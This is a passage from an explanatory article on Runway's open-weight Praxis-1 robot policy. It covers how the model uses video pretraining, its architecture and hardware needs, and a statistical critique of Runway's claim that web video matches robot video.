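# How Runway's Praxis-1 turns video pretraining into robot control

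## What is Praxis-1, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Praxis-1 is an AI model that controls robots. Runway, a company known for its video generators, announced it on 30 September 2026 and released it on 11 November 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained network and run it on their own machines. It has 27 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). It predicts what the robot's cameras will show over the next moments together with the movements the robot should make.

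The model's inputs are camera images, the robot's state (roughly, the current positions of its joints and grippers) and a task in words. From these, Runway says, the model predicts the actions that carry out the task. The first demonstration in Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) uses the instruction "Pick up the tennis ball and put it in the box." In *Runway Praxis-1*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, Park (2026) points out that the robot in the video has two arms and that a baseball lies on the same table. A robot that reached for any ball would sometimes pick up the baseball, so the wording of the instruction has to affect the movement.

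Praxis-1 plans only the next 1.6 seconds of a job, the robot carries out that plan, and the model plans again from fresh observations, according to *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026), an article in the Polish technology publication Spider's Web. In the tennis-ball task, one plan might only bring an arm close to the ball. If the ball rolls, the next camera images show its new position and the next plan can follow it. The computation has to keep pace with the robot, or the arm will stop and wait between plans.

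### Two starting points for a robot policy

Roboticists call a model of this kind a policy. A policy π takes the robot's observation o at time t, usually with an instruction l, and outputs the next k actions the robot should take, a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+k−1). This sequence is called an action chunk. Each action may be a joint command, a small displacement of the hand, or a command to open or close the gripper.

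What counts as an action depends on the robot's embodiment, meaning its particular body, with its own joints, grippers and cameras. *π0* (2024), which describes an influential earlier policy, combines training data from single-arm robots, dual-arm robots and arms on mobile bases, and notes that these robots differ in how they can move and how they represent an action. For example, six joint angles that work on one arm may be meaningless on another.

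A world model instead predicts how a scene will change over time, often by generating video, but does not by itself choose actions. For example, given a picture of a box on a table and a description of a push, it outputs frames in which the box slides.

Developers now build general-purpose robot policies in two main ways, which differ in what the network learns before it sees any robot data. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a model pretrained on images and text. (Pretraining is the long first round of training on general data.) That model learned to produce words about what it was shown. *π0* says that starting there lets a VLA inherit general knowledge, semantic reasoning and problem-solving abilities. Developers then train the model further to output robot actions. A world action model, or WAM, such as Praxis-1, starts from a pretrained video or world model instead. That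 model learned to generate video, often from a written description, so its training already covered how scenes look as they change. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* similarly says that a VLA typically learns to map observations and instructions directly to actions, while a WAM also learns how the world is likely to change.

Given the instruction "pick up the red mug", a VLA starts with a good grasp of which object the words refer to. It has to learn mostly from robot data how the mug moves when fingers close on it and which motor commands make that happen. NVIDIA's review of the field, *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, uses the term "grounding gap" for the shortfall between what a model captures about language and what it can reliably make happen. Robot training can also damage the model's earlier abilities. The review cites work that found this in VLAs, and other work that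 shields the language and vision part of the network from the action training to prevent it. A WAM starts with a link between words and visible change, because a text-conditioned video generator has to turn "a hand lifts a red mug" into frames in which this happens. It still has to get from the visible change to the motor commands.

### Why Runway wants robots to learn from video

Runway's argument starts from the scarcity of robot training data. Robot policies learn mainly from demonstrations, usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while the system records the camera images and commands. One person operating one robot for an hour yields at most an hour of data. Runway says that every robotics project aiming at large-scale deployment faces this scarcity, and that there is no practical way to collect enough data for uses with frequent edge cases, such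 as household robots or autonomous driving.

Few in the field would dispute that robot data is scarce. DROID, which NVIDIA describes as a large real-world dataset, holds just over 50,000 demonstrations, all from one type of arm. The electronics maker Xiaomi, presenting its own policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, writes that the lack of large-scale, high-quality data has been the main limit on scaling policies. Xiaomi took a different approach from Runway, pretraining on 100,000 hours of "embodiment-free" data, which people record without a robot. Agreement about the shortage therefore doesn't show that ordinary video is the remedy.

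Video, by contrast, is plentiful. Runway argues that no lab steering robots by hand could ever record as much ordinary activity as the public puts online in a single day. It adds that the supply is becoming infinite as generated video comes to match real video. This second argument is weaker, because a model trained on generated video would learn the generator's mistakes about physics. The training data for Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's open world model, illustrates the imbalance between video and action data. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports 348 million videos of real-world dynamics and 8 million action samples.

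To predict the next frames of a video correctly, a network has to capture a good deal about how objects behave. It must predict, for example, that a cup falls when it slides off a table and that a cloth folds where fingers pinch it. Runway says that a model learns from video how objects behave, how hands move and what a task looks like partway through, and that a robot policy with this background has "an enormous head start on one built from action data alone". It compares the process with language models, which learn from general text and then work in settings that differ from their training data. If Runway is right, the quality of a policy is limited by the amount of general video a model can learn from rather than by the number of robot demonstrations.

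That quotation compares video pretraining with learning from action data alone, which is a weak baseline because the leading VLAs are also pretrained, on images and text. There is less evidence that video gives a better start than images and text do. The review *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* gives three main reasons why it might. Video pretraining may teach a model how language relates to physical change, it may keep a policy from overfitting to a small robot dataset, and it is usually easier to work out which action leads to a known outcome than to go straight from an instruction to an action. But the review labels all of these hypotheses, supported by simulations and some early real-world results, with no clean matched comparisons so far. *Beyond VLAs* is more confident, and credits NVIDIA research with showing that WAMs adapt to new robot bodies with fewer demonstrations than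 VLAs need. NVIDIA develops both kinds of model, and the review predicts that a hybrid will eventually win.

### What ordinary video leaves out

The tennis-ball example reveals a gap in the argument. A home video of someone putting a ball in a box shows the hand, the ball and the box, but it doesn't record motor commands, such as joint angles or gripper force, that a robot controller could replay. Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *ViPRA* that videos of people and robots capture rich physical interactions, but most lack labelled actions, which limits their use in robot learning.

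Even a perfect account of the person's muscle movements would not be enough to control the robot, because the robot has a different body. A six-axis industrial arm and a humanoid can both lift a tennis ball, and the ball's motion may look much the same on video, but the two robots need very different commands.

A small experiment in NVIDIA's review shows both the promise of video pretraining and its weakness. Veo 3.1, a Google video generator with no special training for robot control, received a single picture of a robot arm in front of a toaster. The prompt asked for a video in which the arm pushes the toaster's lever and then picks up an orange. Veo produced smooth motion towards both objects, in the right order, against a stable background. But the arm didn't push the lever all the way down, and at points it seemed to pull it up. The two-fingered gripper turned into a hand with four fingers,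 and almost at once the arm became a different robot with fewer joints. This was one attempt with one prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Still, the result fits the theory well, because the video was fairly accurate about how the task should look but not about the robot performing it.

Developers therefore have to connect predicted video to a real robot's commands. Some researchers try to learn part of this connection from video itself, as in *ViPRA* and in LAPA, a method described by NVIDIA that infers action-like variables from videos without action labels. The more direct approach is to use data from robots, which pairs images with commands. According to Spider's Web, watching a film does not give a robot a new skill, and developers still have to adapt Praxis-1 to each machine's construction, cameras and mechanisms.

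Runway's own claims have become more modest and more plausible. In its September announcement, the company promised a generalist policy that works across any embodiment or environment, "no matter how complex". In its November release, it says that one version of the model has adapted to a variety of robots "with light fine-tuning", meaning some further training on a smaller dataset. Video can reduce the amount of robot data a developer needs, but the size of that reduction has to be measured.

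### From Gen-4.5 to Praxis-1

Runway came to robotics through its video models. In early December 2025 it launched the video generator Gen-4.5, which ranked above Google's and OpenAI's models on the Video Arena leaderboard, according to the TechCrunch article *Runway releases its first world model*. Runway told TechCrunch that building a world model first required building a really good video model.

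The world model followed on 11 December. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents a family of models, built on Gen-4.5, that generate video frame by frame in real time and respond to control signals such as camera movements, audio or robot commands. The family had separate variants for explorable environments (GWM Worlds), conversational characters (GWM Avatars) and robot manipulation (GWM Robotics). *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Runway made each variant by training Gen-4.5 further on data from its domain, and describes the robotics data as unspecified.

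Runway offered GWM Robotics for two purposes. One was simulation, in which the model takes a robot's actions and generates video of the results, so a developer can see what a policy would do without using any hardware. To test how far such simulations can be trusted, Runway later ran eight VLAs inside its world model, using a Franka Panda arm, and compared human ratings of their progress with the results on real robots. Park reports 1,450 simulated runs, more than 16,000 ratings and a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real scores. This is good evidence that the video model captures the consequences of actions, but it doesn't yet show that the model can choose actions, because the VLAs chose them in this test.

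The other purpose was to serve as the backbone of a policy, which takes in observations and outputs actions. By May 2026, Runway was offering GWM-1 as a policy model fine-tuned for a customer's hardware and tasks, and licensing it to companies that wanted to train their own policies. Praxis-1 continues this work. Runway calls it its first open-weight world action model, built on the same large-scale video pretraining as its general world models. The main change for robot makers is that they can now download the model instead of needing a licence agreement or a custom project.

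### The release and the reasons for open weights

When Runway announced Praxis-1 in September, outsiders could not yet check much. The announcement was mostly demonstration videos, with one chart of results and no task success rates. By 29 October, Park noted, Runway had still not published the model's weights, licence or size, or a paper. Meanwhile, three early partners were running the model on their own machines: Noble Machines on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on a six-axis industrial arm and Ultra on a dual-arm warehouse robot.

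Runway released Praxis-1 publicly on 11 November with a technical writeup, *Praxis-1: From Video Pretraining to Robot Control*, and benchmark results, including a 46.2% success rate on NVIDIA's simulated test RoboLab-120. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) lists the weights, the code for running the model (inference) and the code for fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning code can update the whole network or use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the code is on GitHub. Both are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products. The list does not include the pretraining videos, which a lab would need to repeat the work from the beginning.

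Runway gives a political and a practical reason for opening the weights. The political reason is American leadership in "physical AI", or AI that acts through machines. In September, Runway linked this leadership to regaining a global lead in manufacturing, to productivity, and to the security of the United States and its allies. It said American models for physical uses lack the openness and interoperability needed to get there. But the Apache 2.0 license gives a robot maker in Shenzhen the same rights as one in Ohio, so any national benefit would have to come from American firms having a common model to build on.

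The practical reason, which follows closely from the embodiment problem, is that open weights let hardware developers run, inspect and adapt the model themselves. Every new robot body needs some adaptation, and the company that builds the robot usually has the best data for it but may not want to send that data to a supplier.

Runway also presents Praxis-1 as building on its work in a coalition to support open world models, which NVIDIA introduced alongside Cosmos 3 on 1 June 2026. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) names Runway, Agile Robots and Black Forest Labs among the initial partners. Runway still has something to sell around the free model, and in the release it invites companies planning a deployment to contact its robotics team.

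## How is Praxis-1 built, trained and run?

Runway describes Praxis-1 as a mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer. A diffusion transformer is a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in several steps until video or actions remain. In a mixture of experts, only some parts of the network run for a given input or step. Both features affect how long the model takes to plan, which matters because a robot policy has to plan while the robot is working.

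### One control step

Runway's *Policy Model* includes a sample program for controlling a robot with the company's earlier policy, which it built on GWM-1. The program first gives the policy one camera image and a task, "Pick up the red cup and place it on the shelf". Then, in a loop, it captures a new camera frame, reads the robot's state, sends both to the policy and carries out the action chunk that comes back. The format of the state varies by robot, since two arms have more joint positions than one. Praxis-1 takes the same kinds of input and also returns actions, though its code may arrange the loop differently.

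Inside a model that predicts video and actions jointly, a control step usually goes like this:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into latents, a compact numerical form of the frames. Other small networks convert the instruction and the robot's state into vectors that the transformer can read.
2. The model splits all of this into units called tokens. It adds further tokens for the future frames and the future actions, and fills these with random noise.
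3. The transformer processes all the tokens together. For the noisy ones, it estimates the direction of change that would make them look more like real video and real actions, and moves them part of the way.
4. It repeats this until little noise is left.
5. The action tokens become a chunk of commands for the robot. A decoder can turn the video tokens into visible frames.

The transformer denoises video and actions together, so each can influence the other. For example, if the partly denoised video shows the left arm reaching for the cup, the partly denoised actions can shift toward moving the left arm.

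*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamZero, a world action model from NVIDIA that is comparable to Praxis-1. One public fine-tune of it, *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2*, gives an idea of the sizes involved. It uses three cameras, clips of 33 frames at 320×176 pixels, and chunks of 24 actions. Each action consists of 14 joint values, so a chunk contains 24 × 14 = 336 numbers. The 33 frames from one camera contain about 1.9 million pixels, each with three colour values. Even after compression, most of the computation in such a model goes into the video.

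Praxis-1 plans 1.6 seconds ahead, according to Spider's Web. The number of actions in each plan depends on how often the robot accepts a new command. It would be 24 at 15 commands per second and 80 at 50. By comparison, the smallest policy in NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family produces 32 actions at a time for a robot that receives 15 commands per second, so each plan covers about 2.1 seconds. The model itself can run much less often, because each run supplies many commands.

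The commands also need an agreed format. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 policy uses eight absolute values, the target positions for seven joints and the gripper. The DreamZero fine-tune uses relative values, which specify how far each joint should move from its present position. A value of 0.1 might mean "go to 0.1 radians" in the first format and "turn by another 0.1 radians" in the second. A developer who adapts Praxis-1 to a new robot therefore has to convert the recorded demonstrations to the format the training code requires, and convert the model's output back before it reaches the motors.

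The number of denoising steps greatly affects speed because each step repeats some of the network's computation. Some policies repeat only a small part of the network. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 VLA processes the images and instruction with a large backbone, then runs a separate action head once per denoising step, four times by default. A model that denoises video along with the actions has to repeat far more of its computation.

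### What the experts can specialise in

The whole network has 27 billion parameters. How many run at once depends on how the designers divided the experts, which they can do by noise level, token or type of data.

A model can split its experts by noise level, using one for the noisy early steps of denoising and another for the cleaner late steps. This split is possible because the early steps set the rough layout of the scene and the main movements, while the late steps fill in detail. The open video generator Wan 2.2 T2V-A14B works this way, and NVIDIA's *Model Release Log* lists it as "two-stage". It has 14 billion active parameters, hence the "A14B" in its name. If Praxis-1 had two equal experts split this way, 13.5 billion parameters would run at each step, and every plan would use both experts in turn.

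In a split by token, a small router inside the network sends each token to a few of many experts. Sand.ai's video generator *MAGI-2* (2026) has 480 billion parameters but uses only about 28 billion of them for each token, so it does roughly as much computation per token as an undivided model the size of Praxis-1. NVIDIA promotes this design for its robot computer Jetson Thor, saying it lets a device run a very large model with the latency of a much smaller one. The design saves computation but not memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so the device has to keep all of them available.

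A model can divide its experts by type of data, with one for video and one for actions. Video tokens pass through one set of weights and action tokens through another, and the two experts exchange information in shared attention layers. *OpenWAM*, a research framework from Stanford, adds such an action expert to a 5-billion-parameter video model. Cosmos 3 has a related division, with one transformer for reasoning and text and another for generating images, video, sound and actions. Separate video and action experts suit a world action model because developers can add a new action expert to a video network they have already trained. This split does little to reduce the computation needed to generate video, though, because video tokens still go through the whole video expert.

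In its release announcement, Runway calls Praxis-1 a mixture of experts but doesn't specify the kind or the number of active parameters. It refers readers to the technical writeup for the architecture. The label fits any of these designs, and the choice makes a considerable difference to anyone buying hardware because it affects how much computation each step needs. Two equal experts split by noise level would halve that computation, and a split by token could cut it much further. With a split by type of data, the amount would depend on how many of the 27 billion parameters belong to the video expert, probably most of them.

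### From general video to a particular robot

Praxis-1's training starts with general video and ends with data from the robot that will use the model. In general, developers train a joint model by taking a real recording, adding noise to it and scoring the network on how well it estimates the way back to the original, which is the flow-matching rule. The score usually combines two errors:

L = L(video) + λ · L(action)

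Here λ sets the weight of the action term relative to the video term. Ordinary films have no recorded actions, so only the video term applies to them, while both terms apply to robot demonstrations.

**Video pretraining.** Praxis-1 learned mainly from third-person video, filmed from an onlooker's viewpoint, rather than from teleoperated demonstrations. The source for this is Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written digest of coverage in The Robot Report.

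Runway says Praxis-1 shares its video pretraining with the company's general world models. This could mean that Runway made Praxis-1 by training Gen-4.5 further, as it did with its GWM-1 models. It could also mean that Praxis-1 is a different network trained on similar video with similar methods. If it is a smaller network, Gen-4.5's good results in video generation are a poor guide to what Praxis-1 has learned about physics.

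**Robot training.** Le Fil Robotique reports that Runway trained Praxis-1 on manipulation tasks ranging from lifting cans to packing gift bags. The bags are harder to handle because they bend and crumple, so the robot can't rely on a fixed grasp point. Runway also says that Google's RT-1 robot never appeared in the training data. That makes the robot a fair test of whether the model can adapt to an unfamiliar body.

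At this point, developers can either update the whole network or freeze the video part while they train the action part. Freezing protects what the model learned from general video. Updating everything lets the video part adapt to robot grippers and views from wrist-mounted cameras, which are rare in films, but it risks overwriting earlier knowledge if the robot dataset is small.

Results from other world action models suggest that an additional training stage between general video and the final task helps. OpenWAM trained its video model on more than 10,000 hours of robot video before adding the action expert. It also made the video model causal, meaning that the model predicts each moment only from earlier ones. In the version that generates video first and derives actions from it, success on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks, rose from 68.4% to 97.8%. The robot video and the causal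 design both contributed to this gain, and the figure does not separate their effects.

NVIDIA ran a cleaner comparison with Cosmos 3. It trained two policies for the same robot arm with the same recipe, data and computing power. One policy started from the base model, and the other from a version already trained on actions from several domains. Success on RoboLab was 28.1% for the policy that started from the base model and 36.8% for the other. Training on many kinds of action data therefore appears to help a model even before it is trained on the target robot. NVIDIA calls the result clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture, but the comparison supports that conclusion less well because the policies differed in their earlier training.

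This stage can be expensive. NVIDIA's validated run for the 4-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 policy used 256 GB200 processors for about 68 hours, or roughly 17,400 processor-hours. At $6.25 an hour, the price the DreamZero fine-tune lists for a related chip, the B200, that run would cost about $109,000. Praxis-1 has almost seven times as many parameters, so training it on the same number of examples would probably cost several times more. Developers who download the finished weights don't have to pay for this stage.

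Runway said it would use the partner tests before the public release to check effectiveness and safety, and to find and close gaps. The partners' experience may therefore have influenced the weights Runway released in November.

In the last stage, the user trains the model further on demonstrations from one robot, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Runway points developers to tutorials in NeMo AutoModel, NVIDIA's software library for training large models.

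### How much memory it needs

A processor can only run the model quickly if the weights fit in its memory. At 16 bits, the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so 27 billion parameters take 54 GB. At 8 bits they take 27 GB, and at 4 bits 13.5 GB. Runway says that Praxis-1 runs "out of the box" on five kinds of NVIDIA hardware, which differ a great deal in how much room they have:

| Hardware | Where it usually sits | Memory | Left after 16-bit weights | Left after 4-bit weights |
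|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Data centre | about 180 GB | 126 GB | 166.5 GB |
| H100 | Data centre | 80 GB | 26 GB | 66.5 GB |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 96 GB | 42 GB | 82.5 GB |
| RTX 5090 | Workstation | 32 GB | does not fit | 18.5 GB |
| Jetson Thor | On the robot | 128 GB, shared with the main processor | 74 GB | 114.5 GB |

The remaining memory has to hold the intermediate results of the computation, and possibly a separate text encoder and video decoder. These can take up many gigabytes when the model predicts long clips from several cameras.

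The RTX 5090 is the only card on the list that cannot hold the 16-bit weights, which alone need 22 GB more memory than it has. Developers can get around this with quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. At 8 bits the weights fit with only 5 GB to spare, and at 4 bits they fit comfortably. But quantisation rounds every weight, and small errors in a robot's movements can make its gripper miss an object. Success rates that Runway measured at one precision might therefore not hold at a lower one.

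The alternative is to keep some weights in the computer's main memory and copy them to the card when needed. A fast connection moves about 60 GB per second, so copying the missing 22 GB takes more than a third of a second, and an undivided network would have to repeat this at every denoising step. Splitting the model into experts by noise level would make copying more practical, because the card could load one half for the early steps and the other for the late ones. Each half of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 27 GB at 16 bits, so the two transfers would still add about 0.9 seconds to every plan, which is too much for most robots.

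Training needs far more memory than running the model. With a standard optimiser, full fine-tuning stores the weights, their gradients and several running averages, which take around 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 GB for Praxis-1. That would fit on eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total. NVIDIA's *NeMo AutoModel Documentation* describes a benchmark that also uses eight H100s to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model of the same size, with its vision encoder frozen. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory because it usually trains less than 1% of the parameters, but it still has to load the original weights.

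### Is it fast enough?

A plan that covers 1.6 seconds sets a deadline for computing the next one. If the robot carries out a whole plan, then stops and waits while the model computes the next, it moves 73% of the time when computing takes 0.6 seconds and 35% of the time when computing takes 3 seconds.

A better system computes the next plan while the robot is still carrying out the current one. The robot can then move without stopping as long as each computation takes less than 1.6 seconds, but its plans are always slightly out of date. If the robot switches to each new plan as soon as it is ready, and the model then starts on the next, the robot acts on images that are between one and two computing times old, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds if each computation takes 0.6 seconds. A ball rolling at 20 centimetres per second moves 12 to 24 centimetres in that time, so an arm that aimed for its old position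 would miss. A world action model can partly compensate by predicting where the ball will roll, though it can't predict that a person will pick it up.

DreamZero shows how hard it is to compute this quickly. According to a copy of the *DreamZero* repository, its public code takes about 0.6 seconds per run on a GB200 and about 3 seconds on an H100, nearly twice the length of a 1.6-second plan. Both times already include an important optimisation, and DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, about half as many as Praxis-1. Yet Ye and colleagues report that the model controlled a robot in real time at 7 Hz. That leaves about 0.14 seconds for each plan, less than a quarter of the GB200 time.

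A rough formula shows where savings can come from:

time per plan ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens × denoising steps ÷ operations per second

The factor of 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter needs per token. With the clip size from the DreamZero fine-tune, three cameras would produce nearly 6,000 video tokens, assuming that each camera records at 320×176 pixels and that one token covers a patch of 16×16 pixels over four frames, as is common in video models. If all 27 billion parameters processed every token, one denoising step would take about 320 trillion operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and in practice often reaches half of that. Four denoising steps would therefore take 1.3 seconds at best and more likely around 2.6 seconds. This is an estimate from borrowed sizes, not a measurement of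 Praxis-1, but it explains why no developer could simply put a large video generator on a robot and expect it to run fast enough.

DreamZero's public code uses diffusion transformer (DiT) caching to run the full network less often. Successive denoising steps often make nearly the same change, so the program saves the result of one step and reuses it in later steps where a fresh computation would hardly differ. This risks skipping steps that are needed, for example when the gripper is about to touch something and small corrections matter.

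**Fewer tokens.** The robot needs only the actions, so a model could avoid most of its computation by not generating the video. In the example above, the current image from each camera and 24 actions come to about 680 tokens, less than an eighth of the full number. Some world action models can already run this way. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomly left out parts of the input and output during training, so one 6-billion-parameter model can predict the actions alone or the full future along with them, and the user can choose between speed and accuracy at run time. A proposal for the serving software vLLM-Omni, reproduced by Good First Issue, also treats video as an optional output for DreamZero and similar robot models.

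A model that learned from video doesn't always have to generate video while controlling a robot. Runway describes Praxis-1 as predicting "video and actions together", so the network can output both, but a robot might still use it without waiting for finished frames. Skipping the video would deprive developers of frames that show what the model predicts will happen, which can help explain a failed grasp.

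**Lower precision** speeds up a model because processors can do more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits and spend less time moving them. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* measures the effect on π0.5, a much smaller VLA. One run takes about 132 milliseconds at 16 bits, 54 milliseconds at 8 bits and 49 milliseconds with a mixture of 8 and 4 bits. A developer worried about accuracy therefore loses little speed by staying at 8 bits.

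DreamZero's code can split one computation across several processors. Runway supports Praxis-1 in vLLM-Omni, for which vLLM lists several ways to do the same, including placing different experts on different processors. Splitting the computation works well in a data centre, but a robot usually has room and battery power for only one computer.

Jetson Thor, the computer that a robot can carry, is the hardest case on Runway's list. It has four times as much memory as an RTX 5090 but reads it at about 273 GB per second, less than a sixth of the 5090's speed. If a denoising step uses all of Praxis-1's weights, Thor takes about 0.2 seconds per step just to read them at 16 bits. Four steps would therefore take at least 0.8 seconds at 16 bits, or 0.2 seconds at 4 bits. A comparison with π0.5 gives similar results. Praxis-1's weights are about nine times as large as π0.5's, and if computing time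 grew in proportion, one run would take about 1.2 seconds at 16 bits and 0.4 seconds at the lowest precision. Since π0.5 doesn't generate video, Praxis-1 would take longer than this if it produced full clips.

NVIDIA runs its 4-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 policy on Jetson Thor, but serves the 16-billion-parameter version from an RTX PRO 6000 beside the robot, which sends camera images over the network and receives action chunks back. Runway's claim that the larger Praxis-1 runs on Thor is plausible because Thor has enough memory. That doesn't establish that it runs fast enough for a task with moving objects, though low precision and fewer active parameters would help a great deal.

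Runway's videos give indirect evidence of the system's speed. The company labels all the videos in its November release as playing at normal speed, so any long pauses between plans would be visible. In September it showed its own demonstrations at normal speed but played the clips from Noble Machines and Standard Bots at double speed. The videos don't show which processor ran the model, and a robot may move slowly for reasons other than computing time, since developers often limit an arm's speed for safety. Factories care most about cycle time, the time a robot takes to finish one item and be ready for the next. Le Fil Robotique notes that a test at Noble Machines was presented without cycle times.

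For a robot that stays in one place, a server is the easier solution. Runway offers this through Reactor, a hosting service, so a developer can try the model without buying a large graphics card. Sending images to a distant data centre and getting a reply might add a tenth of a second, which is short compared with the computing time. A lost connection is more serious, because the robot then has only the rest of its current plan to follow, at most 1.6 seconds of movement, and needs a safe way to stop when that runs out.

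## Can web video replace robot video in pretraining?

Robot recordings are scarce, so Runway's approach depends on how well ordinary video can replace them. To test this, the company pretrained one series of models on web video and another on video of teleoperated robots, using 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of each. It then fine-tuned the models and measured their final placement error, roughly how far an object ended up from its target. With 1,000 hours of pretraining video, the error was 16.1 cm for web video and 16.0 cm for robot video.

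Runway concludes that policies improve with more third-person video and that the bottleneck "becomes how much general video a model can train on". In November, Runway made the broader claim that web video matches robot video for "policy performance". That announcement gives no scaling figures beyond the September chart, but it refers readers to the technical writeup, which Runway says also covers how the model scales.

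If the conclusion is right, a robot company could stop paying people to steer robots for thousands of hours to collect pretraining data. It would need robot data only for fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller dataset.

### How small a difference could the experiment detect?

The chart's error bars extend one standard error either side of the average over 93 evaluation pairs. A standard error estimates how much an average would typically shift if someone repeated the trials. In *Runway Praxis-1*, Park reads the bars for web video as about ±1.1 cm. The 0.1 cm gap between the two kinds of video is far smaller than that, and Runway notes on the chart that differences smaller than a bar are "not significant".

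But failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that web and robot video work equally well, because measurement error could hide one. If the robot-video result also has a standard error of about 1.1 cm and the two sets of trials were independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 cm. The 95% confidence interval then runs from web video being about 3 cm worse to about 3 cm better.

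That range is wide compared with the other effects in the experiment. Park reads the errors after 10 hours of pretraining as about 18.2 cm with web video and 18.6 cm with robot video. A hundredfold increase in data reduced these errors by only 2.1 cm and 2.6 cm, respectively. So the results can't rule out that an hour of robot video is as useful as a hundred hours of web video, or the reverse.

"Pairs" may mean that both models were tested on the same starting scenes. If so, easy and hard scenes would affect both averages alike, and the comparison could be more precise than this calculation suggests. But the September announcement doesn't define a pair, and the chart gives the uncertainty for each average, not for the difference between them.

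To support a claim of equality, Runway would have to choose a difference too small to matter, such as 1 cm, and run enough trials to rule out anything larger. An error bar of 1.1 cm over 93 trials implies that individual errors have a standard deviation of about 10.6 cm, so narrowing the confidence interval for the difference to ±1 cm would take roughly 860 independent trials per model.

The claim that more video helps is also less certain than the chart suggests. Under the same assumptions, the improvement with web video is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change that large nearly one time in five. Park calls that improvement borderline by Runway's own rule. However, the error fell in both series, by an average of about 2.4 cm, which is a little over two standard errors. More video probably did help, but it is hard to say how much from three points on a curve.

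### From centimetres to completed tasks

Across the three data points, the error with web video falls by about 1 cm for every tenfold increase in data. If that trend continued, 10 million hours of video would bring the error down to about 12 cm, and halving it to 8 cm would take tens of billions of hours. Three points are a poor basis for a forecast, and a larger network might gain more from each extra hour. Still, this evidence suggests that adding web video improves a robot's precision slowly.

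The shallow slope also helps Runway's case. If ten times as much data improves the result by 1 cm, web video could be 1 cm worse than robot video at equal hours and still match it with ten times as many hours, and web video is far easier to find. Runway's practical argument therefore doesn't require the two kinds of video to be equally useful per hour, but it does require web video to keep helping at much larger scales, and the chart stops at 1,000 hours.

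Placement error also doesn't directly measure how often a robot finishes the job, which is what its owner cares about. Two policies with the same average error can have very different success rates. Suppose each tries to drop objects into the centre of a box 20 cm wide. One always misses the centre by 16 cm, while the other lands within 2 cm of it on half its attempts and misses by 30 cm on the rest. Both average about 16 cm, but the first never gets an object into the box and the second succeeds half the time. Errors in Runway's experiment varied widely, so its averages could hide a difference like this.

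The score may also mix different kinds of failure. If a robot never picks the object up, its placement error might be the distance from the object's starting point to the target. A policy that grasps badly and one that aims badly could then get similar scores, although they need different improvements.

Park notes that the September announcement doesn't identify the robot or the placement task, or state how much robot data Runway used for fine-tuning. That amount matters because, with enough demonstrations of one task, a policy can learn it well from almost any starting point, and the choice of pretraining set makes less difference. The curves also begin at 10 hours, so they don't show how well a policy would do with fine-tuning alone.

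### Do the curves describe Praxis-1?

Both curves are labeled "from scratch", a term the September announcement doesn't define. In machine learning, it usually means that a network starts from random weights, but some robotics researchers use it more loosely. In *OpenWAM*, a 2026 study led by Yuran Wang of the National University of Singapore and others, a model trained "from scratch" starts from a pretrained video generator but has had no pretraining on robot or human manipulation data. The study is unrelated to the Stanford framework of the same name.

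On either reading, the curves almost certainly don't measure the model Runway released. They come from a series of models pretrained on different amounts of video, up to 1,000 hours, whereas Praxis-1 is a single model built on large-scale video pretraining. For comparison, Stanford used more than 10,000 hours just to adapt an existing video generator to robots.

Starting from random weights is a sensible way to compare two kinds of data, because earlier training can't affect the result. It is a less reliable guide to training a model like Praxis-1. After a model has trained on a vast amount of web video, another 1,000 hours of it may add little, while 1,000 hours of robot video would contain many grippers, jointed arms and wrist-camera views that are rare on the web. The two kinds of video could therefore be equally useful to an untrained network but differ greatly in their value to one already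 trained on web video.

### General video gives a policy a good start

The evidence is firmer for Runway's broader claim that general video helps robot policies. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford paper, trained the same policy from different starting points and tested it on LIBERO-Long, the set of long simulated tasks. In the version that generates video first and then derives actions from it, the policy succeeded in 20.0% of attempts when it started from random weights and 68.4% when it started from Wan2.2, a general video generator. In the version that generates video and actions together, as Praxis-1 does, success rose from 27.2% to 62.2%.

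This is a large effect, and the comparison is clean because the team kept the architecture and the later training the same. LIBERO-Long has only 500 demonstrations, less than two hours of robot movement. With so little robot data, performance depends heavily on what the network learned beforehand.

Routray and colleagues tried to get more out of ordinary video by extracting a rough substitute for the missing actions. Their method, ViPRA, first trains an encoder that examines a whole clip and describes each change between frames with a few symbols from a set of eight. A decoder then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and these symbols. The symbols can hold very little information, so the encoder has to use them for what moved rather than for the background. Training also compares the apparent motion of pixels in the predicted and real frames, which discourages physically implausible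 movement.

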